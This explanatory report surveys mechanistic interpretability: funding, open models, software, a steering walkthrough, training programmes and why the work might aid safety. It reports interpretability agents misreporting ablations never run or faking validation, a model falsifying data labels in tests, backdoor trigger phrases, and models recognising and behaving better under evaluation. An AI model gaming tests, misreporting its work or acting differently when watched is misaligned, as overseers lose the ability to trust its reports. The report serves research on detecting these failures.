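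AI developers have become customers and possible buyers of interpretability companies. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire and the research lab Transluce among four outside groups that would work on OpenAI's premises to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The other two, METR and Apollo Research, specialise in evaluating AI systems. The same month, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The price would have been at least four times Goodfire's February valuation.

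These ties complicate Goodfire's position as an outside assessor. It has taken money from Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, and OpenAI has considered buying it. OpenAI's rules for the assessments cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. But few organisations can examine a large model's internals, and the more of them depend on AI developers for investment or contracts, the harder it is to find one with no stake in the result.

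Philanthropy paid for much of the field's early growth outside companies. Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Safety papers in general acknowledge Open Philanthropy far more often than any other donor. In the 2026 classification, 120 papers acknowledge it, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and eight for the Future of Life Institute. These counts don't show how much money each funder gave.

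Companies also give outside researchers some support, often as computing rather than cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for the company's Tinker service to researchers who study the safety of open-weight models. The scheme covers many subjects besides interpretability.

Government work on interpretability is harder to count, because governments tend to fund or employ safety researchers without recording interpretability separately. Britain's AI Security Institute was the largest public employer on the 2025 list of technical organisations, with about 50 full-time equivalents listed under evaluations. The count of 122 therefore excludes any interpretability researchers there. ARIA, a British public agency that finances speculative research, had one position on the list, for work on AI systems with provable safety properties.

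Saphra and Wiegreffe warned that this base of support could be fragile. Much of the enthusiasm and some of the money came from people worried about catastrophic risk, and part of that community already doubted in 2024 that mechanistic interpretability would help. If that community lost confidence in the field, they expected many researchers and some generous funding to leave. Two years later, the largest teams have lowered their ambitions for full understanding, but submissions, private investment and AI developers' interest have all increased.

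## Which models, tools and datasets are open to outsiders?

Few university groups or independent researchers can train a large language model, but most interpretability work does not require it. They can download a trained model, software for reading its activations and often a dictionary of its features. Nearly all of this is free. The most complete sets of these resources cover models with up to about 35 billion parameters, while the weights of the models behind ChatGPT and Claude are private.

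### Open models

A researcher who wants to read or change a model's activations needs either the model's weights or a service that runs the model and gives access to its internals. Most outside research uses open-weight models from Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. Neuronpedia, a free website for browsing and steering the features of open models, covers all three families, along with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It also covers GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters that can run on a laptop.

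To find out when a circuit forms and what text the model learned it from, a researcher needs the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, as well as the final weights. Most open-weight releases include only the weights. EleutherAI's Pythia suite, released in 2023, includes all three for models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model has 154 checkpoints, and EleutherAI kept the training text in a fixed order, so a researcher can find the checkpoint at which induction heads appear and look up the text the model had been trained on by then.

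Pythia's models are weak by current standards. The OLMo family from the Allen Institute for AI is more capable. Its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, also come with their data and checkpoints. Barez and colleagues describe a companion tool, OLMoTrace, that searches the training data for word-for-word matches with a model's output.

### Software for reading and changing activations

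Ordinary software for running a language model returns text and discards the activations. Interpretability libraries add hooks, which are named points in the computation where a user's function can save or replace a value.

Neel Nanda wrote the best-known library, TransformerLens, after he left Anthropic and found that the open tools for this work were poor. An example in its documentation uses three lines of code to load GPT-2 on an ordinary processor and return the model's predictions and activations. For years the library's main weakness was its limited coverage of models. Its developers had to rewrite each new kind of model inside the library, so support lagged behind new releases and mistakes in the rewriting could cause errors. Version 3.0 keeps each model's original code and attaches the hooks through an adapter. According to Larson's *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026), it supports 48 architectures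 and about 9,000 models; version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families.

The change can confuse people who follow older tutorials. Earlier versions rearranged a model's weights on loading, which simplified some analyses without changing the model's predictions. Version 3.0 leaves the weights as they are, so activations may not match those in a tutorial unless the user turns on a compatibility mode.

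The main alternative, nnsight, comes from a group at Northeastern University. It also works on a model's original code and can run experiments on a remote computer. A newer library, interp-engine, is built for speed. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, reports that it processes DeepSeek-V4-Flash over 40 times as fast as the standard Transformers library. Its developers compared its outputs with those of other interpretability software on more than 50 models and found several errors in the other programs. A surprising result is therefore worth repeating in a second library before anyone bases a theory on it.

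### Remote access to very large models

The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take 810 gigabytes, which exceeds the combined memory of five Nvidia H200 data-centre chips. Commercial services run such models cheaply, but they normally return only the text the model generates.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a publicly funded American service that runs large open models and lets researchers read and change their activations. It uses H200 and A40 chips in a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. A researcher writes an experiment with nnsight, tests it on a small model on their own computer and then sends the same code to NDIF. The service keeps one copy of the large model loaded and runs many people's experiments on it. Some experiments last a fraction of a second. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1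 405B among the hosted models, and NDIF offers to load others on request, including checkpoints.

Access to NDIF's hosted models is free but may depend on where a person works. NDIF's *Get Started* describes all the models as open for public use with a key, while *The Fabric* restricts the publicly funded computing to educational and research users with an American affiliation or collaborator. Others can still run nnsight on their own hardware. NDIF also has a web application, Workbench, for running experiments without writing code.

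### Ready-made feature dictionaries

Probes and steering vectors take little compute to make. A sparse autoencoder takes much more, because it has to learn thousands of features from billions of activations, and each layer usually needs its own. Before 2024, outside researchers mostly had sparse autoencoders for small models or for single layers. Google DeepMind then released Gemma Scope, which covers every layer of two Gemma 2 models, and a larger successor for Gemma 3. Alibaba's Qwen Team followed in May 2026 with sparse autoencoders for its own models, described in *Qwen-Scope* (2026).

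The table draws on *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) and the Qwen Team's paper. The totals for Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope come from multiplying out the releases listed in their papers.

| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Qwen-Scope (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, some layers of 27B | All ten Gemma 3 models, 270M to 27B | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B |
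| Dictionaries | Over 2,000 | Over 9,000 | 544 |
| Features in the widest dictionary | About 1 million | About 1 million | About 131,000 |
| Training text per dictionary | 4 to 16 billion tokens | No total given | No total given |
| Stored data | About 22 petabytes | About 110 petabytes | No total given |
| Computing | Over 20% of GPT-3's training | No total given | No total given |

Many of these dictionaries are variants of one another. Lieberum and colleagues count just over 400 in their main release, and 2,000 when they include versions with different levels of sparsity. They estimate that the main release contains more than 30 million features, but expect many to overlap.

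The computing figure best shows what a newcomer is spared. A fifth of GPT-3's training is roughly 6 × 10²² arithmetic operations. One Nvidia H100, a standard chip for training AI, would take about five years to do that many at 40% of its peak speed. Google DeepMind (2024) put the amount of computing at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B, which is nearly the same number.

Storage is an obstacle too. For one location in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, the activations from 8 billion tokens fill about 100 terabytes. Google stored them so that it could train many dictionaries on the same activations without running the model again each time. By December 2025 its total storage needs had grown about fivefold, to the 110 petabytes reported in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

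Training a single dictionary is much more manageable. Lieberum and colleagues needed 45 milliseconds to process 4,096 activations for a dictionary with 131,000 features, using eight of Google's older TPU v3 chips. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day, so a university group can train a dictionary for one layer. The big public releases matter most for questions that involve every layer, such as how a feature changes from layer to layer.

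Neuronpedia also lists dictionaries from smaller groups: one from Goodfire for Llama 3.3 70B, a set from Fudan University's OpenMOSS team for Llama 3.1 8B, and several by the researcher David Chanin for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. Many of these cover only one middle layer. Nobody outside the large companies has matched the Google and Alibaba releases, and it is uncertain whether such releases will continue. The Google DeepMind team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it hopes others will find the release useful.

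### Feature browsers and circuit tracing

A downloaded dictionary comes without labels for its features, and finding the texts that activate each one takes a lot of computing. Neuronpedia has already found these texts for tens of millions of features and gives each feature a short machine-written label. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) count more than 64 million searchable features from Gemma 3 alone in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the site, and its code has been open since March 2025.

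The site also hosts tools that do not rely on dictionaries. One translates an activation into an English description, and Anthropic trained it for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Users get 120 free requests an hour, of up to 16 tokens each. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026), the site's developers warn that the descriptions can be wrong or made up.

Building attribution graphs used to require several pieces of software that did not work together. The open library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) combines the steps. It computes the graph for a prompt, removes the weak connections, displays the rest for the user to label, and lets the user change a feature in the model to test the explanation. The transcoders are often much larger than the model itself, so the library keeps parts of them on disk until they are needed. It can therefore handle models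 of up to 14 billion parameters on a single graphics processor (GPU), compared with 2 billion in earlier open work. Small models run in Google Colab, a free hosted notebook, and Neuronpedia offers the same function in a browser without code.

Since January 2026, circuit-tracer has worked with any model in the widely used Transformers library, but somebody still has to train transcoders for that model. Long prompts are also a problem because the number of active features grows with the length of the text. The graphs don't show how attention patterns are computed, because circuit-tracer treats those patterns as fixed. A version from the OpenMOSS team adds this information, and Neuronpedia offers it for one model, Qwen3-1.7B, according to Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*.

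The slowest step for a person is usually grouping dozens of related features into a few labelled units. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model do this using the feature descriptions. They tested it on 100 prompts about capitals that require an intermediate step, such as identifying a city's state before naming the state's capital. On 97 of them, the model's groups included one for the intermediate step. Automated scoring rated its groups as interpretable as those made by people. The researchers then had the first model label 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text, while a second picked out those worth a person's time.

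### Shared benchmarks

Two public benchmarks from 2025 let researchers compare new methods with older ones on the same problems. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, covers four tasks and five models. It separately scores methods for finding the components of a circuit and methods for finding where a model represents a particular intermediate value. SAEBench scores sparse autoencoders on how accurately they reconstruct activations and on several practical tests.

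SAEBench includes a test for absorption, which makes broad features unreliable as detectors. For example, a feature for words beginning with S may stay inactive on "snake" because a narrower snake feature already accounts for the word. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* shows a mean absorption score of 0.08 for one Gemma Scope dictionary, where 0 would mean none. Such scores help researchers choose between dictionaries, but researchers can't check a dictionary against the complete list of features in a real model, because nobody knows that list. SynthSAEBench makes this check possible by using artificial data built from about 16,000 known features, though good results there may not carry over to real activations.

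### One session from start to finish

A newcomer can combine these resources in a small experiment. Gemma 2 2B is a reasonable model to use because it fits on modest hardware, and Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* page recommends that beginners start with the older Gemma Scope demonstration. The dictionary with the absorption score of 0.08 is suitable. It has about 16,000 features and covers the residual stream after layer 12, near the middle of the model.

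**Hardware.** The browser steps run on Neuronpedia's computers and need only an internet connection. For the steering experiment, the model's 2.6 billion weights take up about 5 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the dictionary adds 0.3 gigabytes. A GPU with 8 gigabytes of memory is enough, as is a free Colab notebook with a GPU. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of ordinary memory also works, but more slowly. To download Gemma, users need a free Hugging Face account and must accept Google's licence.

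**Finding a feature.** To find a feature for cats, a user can search Neuronpedia's labels for "cats", or have it run a sentence such as "The kitten purred and licked its paws" through the model and list the most active features. Searching with a sentence is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the label being right. The Qwen Team describes another method that doesn't need a browser. The user runs the model on texts about cats and texts about other things, then picks the feature whose average activation differs most between the two sets.

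The page for each feature shows the texts that activate it most, how often it is active, and which next tokens it makes more likely. The strongest examples can mislead, because a feature that responds most strongly to cats may also respond weakly to every other pet, so the weaker examples are worth reading too. Users can also enter their own text on the page. To test an apparent cat feature, they could try a paragraph about a dog, the phrase "CAT scan", and a description of a cat that never uses the word. If the feature responds to "CAT scan" but not to the description, it probably responds to the spelling rather than the animal.

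A researcher can use the feature to steer the model. The feature's direction is its column in the decoder matrix W_dec, a list of 2,304 numbers. The researcher scales this column to length 1 to get a vector v, then adds αv to the activation x at every token at layer 12. The right strength α depends on the model. A sensible starting value is about a fifth of the average length of x on ordinary text, leaving out the marker that opens the text because its activation can be far larger than the rest. To test the effect, the researcher can give the model 20 neutral openings, such as "On Saturday I decided to", generate five continuations of each, and count how many of the 100 mention cats. The researcher can then increase α if nothing changes, or reduce it if the text becomes repetitive.

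**Run the control.** A large enough push in any direction will change what a model writes. To check that the direction matters, draw 2,304 random numbers from a normal distribution, call the list g, and scale it to the same length as v:

r = g / ‖g‖

The next step is to add αr at the same layer and tokens, with the same α and the same 20 openings. One random vector could be unusual, so this step uses ten and averages the results. The numbers below are invented to show what a clear result would look like.

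| Run | Continuations that mention cats | Continuations in normal English |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Cat feature added | 57 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Random vector added (average of ten) | 1 of 100 | 94 of 100 |

Results like these rule out the size of the push as the explanation for the cats. But a random vector is a weak control, because in 2,304 dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to almost every direction that later layers respond to. Adding another feature from the same dictionary at the same strength is a harder test. If a feature for dogs or furniture also fills the text with cats, the original label was too specific. Fixing the openings and the counting method before looking at the results also helps, since it is easy to try dozens of features and report the one that worked.

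For later projects on Gemma 3, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page recommends dictionaries with about 64,000 or 256,000 features and medium sparsity. The page's sample code uses layer 12, but the recommended set for this model covers only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29, so a beginner who copies the code should change the layer to one of these.

### What stays closed

Outsiders can't study the strongest commercial models this way. Users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can send and receive text, but they can't read or change the models' activations. Researchers at the companies can do both. Anthropic, for example, uses sparse autoencoders to study safety-related behaviour in its own models.

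Companies do publish some of what they find in their closed models. Neuronpedia displays attribution graphs that Anthropic made for one such model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and lets visitors make their own graphs for open models (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). Outsiders can inspect the Claude graphs but cannot try a different prompt or test whether changing a feature has the predicted effect. More often, companies release a new method with versions trained on somebody else's open model, as Anthropic did with its activation-to-text tool. Outsiders can then check the method, but not the company's claims about its own products.

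The largest dictionaries are private as well. In 2024 Anthropic trained one with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. Neither company released its dictionary. The widest dictionaries in Google's Gemma Scope suites have about a million features and are available for only a few layers of each model. A wider dictionary often splits a broad feature into several narrower ones, so outsiders may be working with coarser features than a company's own researchers.

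Open weights do not guarantee practical access either. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes applying standard interpretability techniques to Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, in a single overnight run. The company's engineers modified the software that runs the model so that it would also collect activations. A student has the same legal right to study the model, but would need a large cluster and similar engineering skills.

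Some methods take a lot of compute even on small models. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to all later layers, give the cleanest attribution graphs. But McDougall and colleagues explain that their number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. Google released them only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

### Do findings on small models carry over to larger ones?

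Most published work concerns models well below the frontier. *NDIF*, a Northeastern University conference poster, surveyed 184 recent interpretability studies and found a 40% gap between the models these studies usually analysed and frontier systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. It attributes this to limited computing power. Researchers probably also choose small models because they have the best dictionaries and tutorials.

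Methods have carried over well from one model to another. Sparse autoencoders, for example, now work on models far larger than the one-layer transformer of 2023. But a particular finding may not hold in a different model. Feature 9,000 in one dictionary has no connection with feature 9,000 in another, and researchers always have to find a circuit's exact heads and layers again.

The induction circuit is the best evidence that findings from small models carry over to larger ones. A 2022 study examined models ranging from tiny attention-only transformers to one with 13 billion parameters and found that similar heads formed across that range. The evidence weakened with size, because the researchers could remove the heads from the smallest models and measure the damage, but relied mainly on correlations for the largest.

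Findings also carry over fairly well between versions of one model. McDougall and colleagues made their dictionaries for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by training those for the pretrained versions a little further. They cite earlier Google DeepMind results in which most features survived such a transfer. Researchers know much less about whether findings carry over between models of different sizes and families. For example, McDougall and colleagues say it is an open question whether Gemma 3 4B adds numbers by the method that Anthropic found in Claude. If researchers have not settled this for addition, they have little basis for assuming that a circuit for deception in a small model also exists in a large one.

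A small model may also lack the behaviour researchers want to study. For example, a model that cannot plan over many steps has no planning circuit to find. Google DeepMind gives this as a reason for covering Gemma 3 up to 27 billion parameters, and cites a biological model of that size that helped to identify a possible cancer treatment. The biological model shows that some abilities appear only in larger models, but not whether small and large models use different mechanisms for the abilities they share.

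Researchers can test whether a result carries over to models of other sizes by repeating the experiment on them. Gemma Scope 2 makes this easier because it provides its most detailed dictionaries at the same relative depths in all five sizes of Gemma 3. Zach Goldfine, a newcomer to the field, has built a tool that lets an AI coding agent repeat published experiments on other models. He used it for a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts, testing six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. A result that holds in models from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and then in Llama 3.1 405B through NDIF, is much more likely to be general than one from a single small model. Testing it in a closed commercial model still depends on the model's owner.

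## What does it take to start doing this research?

Someone who can program in Python and knows some linear algebra can run a first interpretability experiment in an afternoon. Learning to produce results that other researchers can rely on takes much longer. Neel Nanda has supervised about 60 people through the MATS training programme, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. He rewrote his guide for newcomers in September 2025, and he calls the field unusually easy to learn alone, because it has plenty of teaching material, needs little computing power and gives quick feedback.

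Testing an idea on a small pretrained model can take seconds or minutes, so a beginner can make a mistake, notice it and try again many times a day.

### From first exercises to a research project

Nanda's first stage lasts at most a month of full-time work, or about 200 hours. The learner revises linear algebra, writes a small transformer like GPT-2 from scratch and gets comfortable with one interpretability library. Nanda considers four techniques essential: activation patching, linear probes, using a ready-made sparse autoencoder, and reading the texts that most strongly activate a feature. In one of his exercises, the learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, uses them to build a steering vector for GPT-2, and has a language model rate how happy the steered text sounds.

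Learners should move on after a month, whether or not they are ready. Nanda often sees people with academic backgrounds spend months reading papers before they write any code. He would rather they skim most papers, study one or two closely, and find out what else they need to learn by running experiments.

The second stage is two to four weeks of throwaway projects, each lasting one to five days. A learner might repeat a published refusal experiment on a newer model, or look for a secret word that researchers have trained a model to hide. Finding the word is good practice because the learner can check the answer.

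Nanda divides research itself into four phases. A researcher picks a problem (ideation), looks around without a firm hypothesis (exploration), tests a specific explanation (understanding) and writes up the result (distillation). He tells beginners to practise exploration and understanding first. They find out within hours whether their code works, but it can take months to find out whether they chose a good question, so he advises them to borrow one from a paper or a mentor at the start. In the third stage, they work in sprints of one or two weeks and drop the project after each sprint unless it is going well.

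Many of the mistakes he describes concern time. Some beginners wait for the perfect project, and others switch projects so often that they never learn how to get unstuck. His rule of thumb is to try another approach after five hours without learning anything, and to consider another problem after two days.

Mistakes about evidence do more harm. Nanda wants researchers to assume a result is false until they have tried hard to disprove it, especially if it is exciting. He also wants them to compare a new method with the simplest alternative and put equal effort into both. He cites RMU, a technique for removing knowledge from a model. Its inventors thought it worked because of a meaningful steering vector, but later researchers found that a random vector worked just as well. A control like the random vector in the cat experiment would have caught this.

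He also warns newcomers off topics he thinks the field has exhausted, including toy models trained on arithmetic, papers that identify one more circuit, and small improvements to sparse autoencoders. In December 2025 he added links to his team's newer work on pragmatic interpretability. This part of the guide reflects his doubts about complete reverse engineering, and someone drawn to ambitious interpretability may reasonably ignore some of it.

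### Exercises, notebooks and reviews

Nanda recommends ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), whose coding exercises are free online. Each exercise explains a method, leaves parts of the code for the learner to write and supplies tests. *New ARENA material* announced eight more sets of exercises in early 2026, each with one or two days of work. Learners can do them in almost any order once they have built a transformer. The SAE exercises have moved, so some section numbers in Nanda's guide are out of date.

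| New exercise set | What the learner does |
|---|---|
| Linear probes | Repeats published work on detecting truth and deception |
| Activation oracles | Questions a model trained to describe another model's activations |
| Attribution graphs | Writes code to build and prune a graph, then uses circuit-tracer |
| Emergent misalignment | Studies models that became broadly harmful after narrow training, and works out why a steering experiment failed |
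| Science of misalignment | Tests whether apparent resistance to shutdown has a harmless explanation |
| Reasoning models | Regenerates parts of a chain of thought to see which ones change the answer |
| Persona vectors | Steers a model's character and limits how far it drifts |
| Investigator agents | Builds an AI agent that tests another model through conversation |

ARENA also runs a four- to five-week course in London. It lists alumni at Apollo Research, METR and Britain's AI Security Institute, and others who went on to MATS.

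The code notebooks that Barez and colleagues released with their 2026 survey reproduce key findings from the methods it covers, so a learner can see a method work on a known case before applying it to a new one. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers practice without a worked answer. Each puzzle is a small network trained on a simple task, such as counting the distinct symbols in a list of ten, and the solver has to work out the network's algorithm.

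The review by Rai and colleagues is the easier one to start with because it groups methods by the question a researcher wants to answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) covers what remains unsolved, which helps readers who already know the methods and need a project. Nanda, a co-author, recommends it but warns readers not to defer to it too much, because opinionated researchers wrote their own sections.

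### Mentored programmes

When Nanda began supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made. A mentor can supply the research question, spot errors and tell a beginner when to give up on an idea. The three programmes below provide this kind of help. They cover AI safety in general, including interpretability.

| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows | SPAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks, full-time | 4 months, full-time | 3 months, 5 to 20 hours a week |
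| Location | Mainly Berkeley and London | Berkeley, London, or remote in the US, UK or Canada | Remote |
| Pay | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | $3,850 a week | None (volunteer) |
| Computing budget | Up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks | About $15,000 a month | Not stated |
| Size | 120 fellows in summer 2026 | Over 200 since early 2025 | Over 200 expected in autumn 2025 |

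MATS fellows meet a mentor for at least an hour a week, and some stay on for a funded extension of six to twelve months. Getting in has become much harder. The acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a comment from inside the programme. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants and 126 offers, or 5.7%. Language models did much of the early screening. Later, 804 people applied to particular mentors, who ranked 189 of them. Nanda chooses his own group through a separate process.

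Applying can take a lot of work. One applicant recorded 22 hours on an unsuccessful MATS application in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025). A rejection is also weak evidence that someone couldn't do the research, because the selection process predicts performance poorly. An internal analysis by MATS (2026) found that all the information in the application combined explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with those ratings. This may be partly because mentors only rate people who were admitted, most of whom had done well on the test.

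To select fellows, Anthropic asks for an application and references, then holds technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. It doesn't require a PhD or previous machine-learning experience, but fellows need their own right to work in the US, UK or Canada because the company doesn't sponsor visas for them. Two fellows led the work on circuit-tracer, the open library for attribution graphs.

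SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) is easier to enter and to combine with a job or degree. People apply to individual projects. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of those who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025 got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Some of that gap may exist because more committed applicants apply to more projects. The choice of project also matters, since the most popular one received 249 applications and the least popular received five.

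Most data on what participants do afterwards comes from the programmes, which use it to attract applicants. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency or security. In an earlier survey, MATS heard from 72 alumni, 46% of those it could have reached, and 78% of them described their work as alignment research. The true share could have been anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others did such work, to about 90%, if all of them did. A 2025 survey was also voluntary, and MATS warns that it over-represents successful alumni.

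Anthropic reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship and over 35% of those in past cohorts joined the company full-time. These figures don't measure the programmes' effect, because people who can win a place might have entered the field anyway. Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed out would help, and MATS could do this because it had 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026.

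### What AI agents do, and what they leave to people

AI agents can now do much of the routine work that once slowed beginners down, such as searching the literature, writing and debugging experiments, labeling features and repeating published studies on new models. Nanda reports that one of his MATS trainees took a day to build a working agent that finds differences between two versions of a model. Tan (2025) reports in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that by late 2025 a general coding agent could already look for a circuit in a given model when asked.

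Tan, whose group is building a second agent to check such work, thinks the bottleneck has moved from running experiments to trusting the results. The checker tests whether the code follows the plan, whether another agent can reproduce the result, and whether the finding holds in new cases. It found some basic failures. One agent's "validation" step looked up whether a component was in a list and never ran the model. Other agents reported ablations that did not appear in their code, or presented correlational checks as causal evidence.

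Tan gave examples rather than error rates, and agents have improved a great deal since his talk in November 2025, so these particular mistakes may be rarer now. But a beginner will have trouble noticing the ones that remain, because a report of an ablation that was never run reads just like a report of a real one. Nanda advises rewriting the key experiments by hand before publishing if an agent wrote most of the code.

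Teachers disagree about how much work learners should delegate to language models. Nanda wants people to write the exercise code themselves and use a chatbot only as a tutor. ARENA used to give similar advice, but *New ARENA material* suggests that more people should use language models to move faster and complete by hand only the exercises that seem worthwhile. The failed steering experiment is a good one to do by hand, since an agent asked to make it work might change the test until it passes.

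How far this research can be automated depends on what a program can check. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that interpretability is a promising case because progress can often be verified automatically, but that simple automation may only help with safety problems that have a well-specified objective. A program can score whether removing a feature changes the output as predicted, but it is much harder to score whether the question was worth asking or whether the explanation leaves out something important. Tan points out that even human reviewers disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise.

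*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026), a research agenda, goes further and proposes tools that would let experts in other fields question and correct a model without knowing how it works inside. A doctor, for example, could ask why a model recommended a drug. Users of such tools would depend even more on someone else having checked the explanations.

### What remains scarce

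The barrier is low for a first experiment but much higher for a career. MATS alone turned away more than 2,000 people in summer 2026, though many of them wanted to work on other safety subjects. A shortage of willing mentors does not fully explain these rejections, since the programme accepted only 27% of those who applied to mentor in its winter 2026 round, according to the comment from inside MATS. Places with suitable mentors and funding are limited. Nanda suggests writing to papers' first authors, who usually have more time than famous researchers, with a specific question or some work that builds on theirs.

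Paid jobs require more than the beginner's path teaches. Nanda says his curriculum is often good enough for academic labs, but that weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team at Google DeepMind rejects otherwise promising researchers. Staff there work in large shared codebases, and short notebook experiments do not prepare people for that. Full-time projects can also cost far more than most people working alone could afford, as the fellowships' computing budgets show.

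The scarcest skill may be testing one's own explanation. Nanda lists recognizing results that only seem to support a claim among the skills that are slow to learn, and he says he is sure that at least one paper he has co-authored in the past year or two is substantially false. If someone with his experience and colleagues still makes such errors, a newcomer working alone with an AI agent will make more.

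Some researchers worry that easy entry fills the field with weak papers. Their worry is reasonable, given the AI-written submissions the 2026 workshop received. Incentives make the problem worse, because public work is a newcomer's best credential and the fellowships advertise their publication counts. Nanda encourages beginners to publish and thinks they overestimate the standard a workshop paper must meet.

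His partial answer is that early projects are for practice and need no write-up, and that a careful negative result is worth more than a poorly supported positive one. Others want to raise the standard for everybody, and Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for claims that other researchers can reproduce and could prove wrong. For a first public project, repeating a published experiment on a new model meets both concerns. SPAR recommends replications to applicants as a way to gain experience, and readers can compare the outcome with a known result. If the original finding doesn't hold, that is also useful to the field.

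## Why might understanding a model's internals make it safer?

Many people join the field because they expect it to make AI safer. Their argument starts from weaknesses in the evidence that developers rely on most, which is behavioural tests and the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It runs as follows:

1. Two models can give the same answers in every test but compute them differently, so they may behave differently in use.
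2. A capable model may recognise a test and behave better during it.
3. A model's written reasoning may leave out whatever led to its answer.
4. The model's activations still carry traces of that computation, and researchers can read them.
5. Developers who find a problem this way can fix it or hold the model back.

Researchers have good evidence, much of it from 2026, that tests and a model's written reasoning can mislead. How well they can read a model's activations depends on the method and the problem. The claim that reading a model helps make it safer is mostly an assumption. Barez and colleagues make this the central question of their survey, and they write that it is not clear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly. In the University of Oxford's announcement of the survey, *Survey explores how understanding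 AI could help make it safer*, they stress that understanding a model does not by itself solve the problem.

### What behavioural tests can miss

The number of runs limits what a test can show when it finds no harmful behavior. If a model does something harmful in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no harmful behavior in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes a simulated research task that Apollo Research gave the model, which falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of finding no falsification. Even 10,000 runs without harmful behavior would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

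That calculation assumes that the test resembles real use. Researchers have trained models to behave normally until a particular phrase appears, and ordinary test prompts may never include that phrase. Two models can therefore get the same test results through different computations, though nobody knows how often ordinary training produces models with triggers like this.

A test also stops resembling real use if the model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each carry out the next step in a simulated workspace. On 9.6% of the tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In Apollo's tests, Astra's rate was 41.1% at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo had only three days for its tests. It concluded that, because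 Astra so often showed awareness of being tested, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

These figures cover only the awareness that a model puts into words, but Anthropic also looks for it in the activations. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator used interpretability tools to review each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored how clearly the internal readouts linked awareness of a test to something the model did. The link was clear enough to count in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

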